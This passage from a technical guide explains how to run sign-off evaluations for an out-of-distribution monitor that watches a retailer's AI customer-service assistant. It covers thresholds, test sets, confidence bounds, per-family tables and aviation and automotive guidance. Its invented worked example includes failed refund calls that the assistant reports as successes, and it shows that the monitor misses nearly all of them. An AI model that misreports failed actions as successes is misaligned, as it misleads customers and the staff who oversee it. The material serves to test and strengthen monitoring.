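The engineers can defend this statement: "With the threshold set to flag 1% of last month's ordinary conversations, this version of the monitor flagged at least 80% of the test conversations in each of these seven task families, none of which we used for training or tuning." They can't conclude that the monitor will flag whatever unfamiliar inputs customers send. The statement should name the seven families so that a manager who wants to know about an eighth can see that it isn't included.

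## What a sign-off evaluation should contain

A sign-off evaluation is the set of tests a detector must pass before anyone relies on its alarms. It should end in a claim as specific as the one the retailer's engineers could defend, with every part supported by a measurement. The order of the steps matters because many misleading results come from choices testers make after seeing how the detector performed.

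### The claim and the cost of errors

Before collecting test data, the engineers write down the claim they hope to make. In it they specify the monitor's version, the conversations used to train the monitor and fit the detector, the kinds of novelty that should cause an alarm, the highest acceptable false-alarm rate, and what the retailer will do after an alarm.

The response to an alarm can be the hardest part to specify. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, and the company Daedalean discuss it in *CoDANN II* (2021), a report on neural networks in aircraft. A taxiing aircraft can brake in response to an alarm, but stopping on a runway may not be safe. At the retailer, a staff member reads the conversation, which is safe but costs money.

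These costs set a minimum for recall. Suppose it costs €2 to read a flagged conversation, and each OOD conversation that nobody reads costs €60 on average. A correct alarm then saves €58 and a false alarm wastes €2. If a share π of conversations is OOD, R is the recall and F the false-alarm rate, the detector pays for itself when

$$58\,\pi R > 2\,(1-\pi)F$$

If one conversation in a thousand is OOD and the false-alarm rate is 1%, a detector needs recall above 34% to pay for itself. If only one in ten thousand is OOD, no detector can pay for itself at that false-alarm rate, and even one with perfect recall would need a rate below 0.29%. The engineers can work out these thresholds before running any test. The retailer's pass mark of 80% is stricter, perhaps because it doesn't want a new kind of failure to continue unnoticed for weeks.

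The engineers also list the kinds of novelty they expect, including harmless ones such as a new language. People who answer complaints or plan new products should contribute to the list, because the team that built the monitor tends to think of the cases it considered during training.

### Training, tuning and test families

The engineers then assign each task family to training, tuning or testing, keeping related families together. Doing this before training saves work, since removing a family later means retraining the monitor. A colleague outside the team should keep the test families until the detector is final.

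The ID conversations need a similar split, with one part for fitting the detector, another for setting the threshold, and a later sample for checking the false-alarm rate. Feng and colleagues set their threshold on the same 2,160 safe conversations on which they measure false alarms, so their rate is 1% by construction. They also used the familiar unsafe test conversations to choose the weight of the OOD score, so they measured recall on those conversations with a detector tuned on them.

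### A threshold fixed before the tests

The engineers choose one threshold on ID data, record it, and use the same threshold for every OOD set. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) argue in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* that an operator has to choose a single threshold without knowing which unfamiliar inputs will arrive.

They tested ODIN on a network trained on CIFAR-10, with two ways of setting the threshold:

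| Data for setting the threshold | False-alarm rate | Missed: Tiny ImageNet | Missed: LSUN scenes | Missed: house numbers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 (ID) | 5.0% | 0.043 × 100 = 4.3% | 11.4% | 50.9% |
| CIFAR-100 (OOD, not in the final test) | 19.6% | 0.5% | 1.9% | 17.0% |

ODIN's AUROC on house numbers was 0.90, but it missed half of them at a threshold set for 5% false alarms. Tuning the threshold on CIFAR-100 reduced misses on all three sets but nearly quadrupled the false alarms. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues accept setting the threshold on either ID or OOD data. For a retailer with a fixed number of staff, ID data is the better choice because it limits the number of alarms.

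### Choosing the test sets

Each type of test set can reveal a different fault, so none of them can replace another:

| Type of test set | The retailer's version | Requirement | Reason for including it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Noise and blank inputs | Random tokens; messages of spaces and line breaks | No misses in 300 of each | A miss points to a software error or a score that fails far from the training data |
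| Structured inputs | One sentence repeated until the message has an ordinary length | No misses in 300 | Some scores treat predictable inputs as familiar |
| Held-out families (near-OOD) | Gift cards, failed refund calls | Recall of at least 80% in each | They are the closest substitute for new customer requests |
| Other sources (far-OOD) | Programming questions | Recall of at least 80% | Some detectors do worse on these than on near-OOD inputs |
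| Benign novelty | Harmless conversations in Swahili | Alarms on at most 10% | Staff have to read every alarm |

The structured inputs should match ordinary ones in simple statistics such as length or, for sensors, mean and variance. Otherwise a detector can pass by using length alone. Selecting inputs that already match is better than altering them. EASA and Daedalean give the example of a dark image that software brightens to the usual level, which may still contain less information than an image taken at that brightness. Cutting long conversations to an ordinary length would similarly remove their endings.

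The engineers also run a trivial detector on every set, using conversation length or the number of tool calls as the score. They decide in advance what to do if it does well. For example, if length alone reaches an AUROC above 0.70, a family passes only if the detector being evaluated also reaches the required recall on conversations of ordinary length. For images, EASA and Daedalean suggest measuring brightness, contrast and entropy and defining an acceptable range for each. These checks can catch some unfamiliar images on their own, so they may be worth keeping in the final system.

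Softmax confidence is a simple baseline. If the new detector does no better on the held-out families, the retailer has no reason to pay for the extra software.

### How many inputs to test

If a detector misses a share p of a family, the probability that it catches n independent inputs without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on the miss rate:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

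For 300 inputs, the bound is 0.99%. For a false-alarm rate F measured on n ID inputs, the 95% margin is approximately

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{F(1-F)}{n}}$$

With F = 1% and n = 2,160, the size of the sample in Feng and colleagues' benchmark, this is 0.42 percentage points. These are some useful cases, all at 95% confidence:

| Result | Number of inputs | Conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No misses | 300 | Miss rate below 1% |
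| One miss | 300 | Miss rate below 1.6% |
| 252 flagged (84%) | 300 | Recall above 80% |
| 54 flagged (90%) | 60 | Recall above 80% |
| 1% false alarms | 2,160 | False-alarm rate between about 0.6% and 1.4% |
| 1% false alarms | 9,500 | False-alarm rate between about 0.8% and 1.2% |

At 10,000 conversations a day, a false-alarm rate of 0.6% to 1.4% means 60 to 140 false alarms a day. If the retailer needs 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than 1%, the engineers must set the threshold so that at most 13 of the 2,160 conversations score above it, instead of 21.

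These figures assume independent inputs. Suppose a language model writes 300 test conversations from 30 templates, ten from each, and the outcomes within a template have a correlation of 0.5. The effective sample size is then

$$\frac{300}{1 + (10-1)\times 0.5} \approx 55$$

ID conversations can also resemble one another, for instance during a sale, so the engineers should draw them from a whole month instead of a single day.

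### How many families to test

More conversations per family can't make up for having few families. Feng and colleagues' best monitor had an average recall of 39.2% over seven families of failure. Each test set contains between 583 and 2,203 conversations, so sampling error from the conversations alone gives the average a 95% margin of only about 0.8 percentage points.

That margin applies to new conversations of the same seven kinds. To estimate the uncertainty about other kinds, a tester can use the bootstrap to resample the families. The tester draws seven families at random with replacement, so some may appear more than once and others not at all, then resamples the conversations within each and calculates the average recall. This is repeated thousands of times.

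Recall differs so much between the seven families that this bootstrap gives a margin of about 26 points. That margin is still too narrow, because seven families are too few for the bootstrap to estimate the spread well. A t-interval, which allows for the small number of families, gives about 35 points. Both methods treat the seven families as a random sample, which they aren't.

### Results for each family

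The main result should be a table of AUROC and recall at the fixed false-alarm rate for each family, with the worst family at the top. The retailer can use recall to see what to expect from the threshold it has chosen, and AUROC to judge whether another threshold might help.

Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend publishing the result for every class as well as the distribution of results over classes. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the detector with the best average over their 64 classes still missed 98% of the Galápagos fur seals, which the classifier tended to confuse with sea lions, and 91% of the cat-faced spiders. The seals were recognisable, since a classifier that had "fur seal" among its classes labelled 92% of the same photographs correctly.

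When engineers test a detector on many families of inputs, the lowest score usually understates the detector's true performance on that family. Suppose the true recall is 85% in each of 20 families, and the engineers test 60 inputs from each. The lowest measured recall will be about 76% on average, just by chance. With 300 inputs each, it will be about 81%. If the sign-off depends on one family, the engineers can measure that family again on new inputs, provided they haven't changed the detector since the first test.

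### A worked verdict

Suppose the retailer replaces the model underneath its monitor, and the engineers have to repeat the evaluation. They adjusted the detector after looking at three of their seven held-out families, so those three are now tuning data. They test on the remaining four and hope to claim that the detector flags new kinds of customer-service task.

They set the threshold on one month of ordinary conversations and check it on 10,000 from the following month. The detector flags 104 of these, so the true false-alarm rate is below about 1.2% with 95% confidence. The staff can read up to 150 flagged conversations a day, so this part passes. The detector also flags 15 of 300 harmless Swahili conversations, or 5%, which is within the limit.

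The other results, all invented, are below. Each set contains 300 inputs.

| Test set | AUROC | AUROC of length alone | Recall | Recall of softmax confidence | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Failed refund calls that the assistant reports as successes | 0.61 | 0.52 | 3% | 2% | Fail |
| Address changes | 0.99 | 0.90 | 88% | 49% | Fail: 41% on conversations of ordinary length |
| Loyalty points | 0.99 | 0.55 | 86% | 58% | Pass |
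| Gift cards | 0.99 | 0.53 | 90% | 64% | Pass |
| Programming questions | 1.00 | 0.61 | 100% | 72% | Pass |
| Repeated sentence | 1.00 | 0.50 | 100% | 6% | Pass |
| Spaces and line breaks | 1.00 | 0.50 | 100% | 100% | Pass |
| Random tokens | 1.00 | 0.50 | 100% | 41% | Pass |
| All eight pooled | 0.95 | 0.58 | 83% | 49% | Not part of the verdict |

The detector fails sign-off because it failed on the refund calls. Four of the eight sets are easy, and they raise the pooled results enough to obscure this failure. Someone who saw only the last row would probably have approved the detector, because its AUROC is 0.95 and its pooled recall is above the 80% pass mark.

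The detector catches fewer than half of the address-change conversations of ordinary length. Its overall result on address changes looks fine because most of these conversations are unusually long. It may still catch most address changes in practice if they stay long, but under the rule the engineers agreed on beforehand, they have to leave this family out of their claim.

The same data support a narrower statement: "At a threshold that flags about 1% of ordinary conversations, this version flags at least 80% of conversations about gift cards and loyalty points, neither of which we used for training or tuning. It misses nearly all failed refund calls that the assistant reports as successes." The second sentence is needed because a manager should know that the retailer must find these calls another way. A simple program could search the tool results for error messages and send the conversations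 that contain them to a member of staff.

### When to repeat the evaluation

The engineers should agree on the reasons for a retest before the detector goes into use:

- **A new or retrained monitor.** Changing nothing but the random seed can alter some detectors' AUROC considerably.
- **A change to the detector.** This includes adding harmless examples to its training data, which may hide harmful conversations of a similar kind.
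- **New tools, products or languages.** These create task families that didn't exist at the time of the test.
- **Drift.** Customers may gradually change what they write about or how they write it.

A change in the number of alarms can be a sign of drift. With 10,000 independent conversations a day and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the daily count has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of about 10, so 130 alarms in a day would be very unusual. Real conversations are not fully independent, so the engineers should compare the count with the variation they saw in earlier months. A sharp fall may also mean that the scores have shifted.

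A detector can't flag changes that don't affect its score, so the engineers should also track simple statistics such as length, language and the share of conversations with tool calls. When one of these moves outside its usual range, they should check the false-alarm rate on a recent sample and repeat the tests on the held-out families.

### Guidance for aircraft and cars

Aviation has some of the most specific published guidance on OOD monitors. EASA's concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (2024) covers systems that assist people or share tasks with them. It builds on the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions under which a machine-learning component is supposed to work. Under this guidance, applicants should design the system to monitor whether its inputs stay within the ODD, in both range and distribution, and should record the results. For complex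 inputs such as images and language, EASA mentions an OOD detector as one possible technique.

When the safety assessment requires numbers, EASA expects a conservative estimate of how often the component will fail. For an OOD monitor, this would mean reporting the lower bound on recall instead of the measured value. EASA also wants applicants to check whether the inputs in operation have drifted from the ones they originally assumed.

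These passages set no minimum recall or maximum false-alarm rate. *CoDANN II* explains that an OOD test has both a false-alarm rate and a miss rate, and that the confidence it needs depends on the safety argument for the whole system. EASA and Daedalean also treat the monitor as an essential component that needs a statistical analysis similar to the main function's. They warn that even a perfect monitor can't guarantee that the system will do its job, only that somebody will learn when the system fails.

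A safety case can determine the numerical requirement for an evaluation. Suppose, as an invented example, that a landing camera encounters unfamiliar conditions in one landing out of 10,000, and the safety case allows at most one missed warning in 10 million landings. The monitor may then miss at most 0.1% of unfamiliar conditions. To show this with 95% confidence, the applicant would need to test about 3,000 independent and representative OOD inputs with no misses. The 300 inputs that suffice for one of the retailer's unit tests would be far too few.

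In response to the EU's AI Act, EASA has proposed more formal rules for aviation, with detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness. A notice by the Czech Civil Aviation Authority, *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025), dates the proposal to 10 November 2025. *Verifiable ODD Coverage in AI-Based Systems* (2026) still uses the concept paper as its regulatory framework.

The main document on AI safety for road vehicles is ISO/PAS 8800, published as ISO's *Road vehicles* (2024). It applies to safety-related systems in mass-produced vehicles. According to ISO, it covers the principles of machine learning but not the details of specific methods such as deep neural networks. An ISO draft's contents list includes a clause on "Metrics, measurements and threshold design", followed by one on deriving safety requirements. This suggests that carmakers have to derive the figures for their own systems.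 BSI's *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for ML components* (2025) applies the framework to software that detects objects on the road.

### A smaller version of the test

A small company could object that all this takes too much work. In the worked example, programs can generate three of the test sets, but people have to collect and check the other five and the Swahili conversations. Those total 1,800 conversations, which take 60 hours to read at two minutes each. Each retest repeats this work, and the engineers may also have to find new families.

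The best place to save is the number of conversations per family. The bootstrap example shows that differences between families cause most of the uncertainty, so seven families with 60 conversations each say more about new tasks than two families with 300 each. ID conversations are cheap because the retailer already stores them, and so are the generated tests. A minimal evaluation could consist of:

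1. a written claim that names the data behind the monitor and the detector;
2. a threshold set on one month of ordinary conversations and checked on the next;
3. generated tests with random tokens, blank messages and repeated text;
4. seven held-out families and one harmless but unfamiliar set, with 60 conversations each;
5. conversation length as a trivial detector and softmax confidence as a baseline;
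6. a table with a separate row for every set.

The engineers would have to read 480 conversations, which would take 16 hours. They could cover more families than in the worked example in about a quarter of the time.

The disadvantage is that a good detector often fails a small test. To show a recall above 80% with 60 conversations, it has to flag 54 of them. A detector with a true recall of 85% would pass only 18% of the time, compared with about 70% with 300 conversations. If the detector narrowly fails on a family, the engineers can collect 300 new conversations and test it again without changing it. They should count only the new conversations, because adding them to the first 60 would give the detector a second chance without correcting for it.
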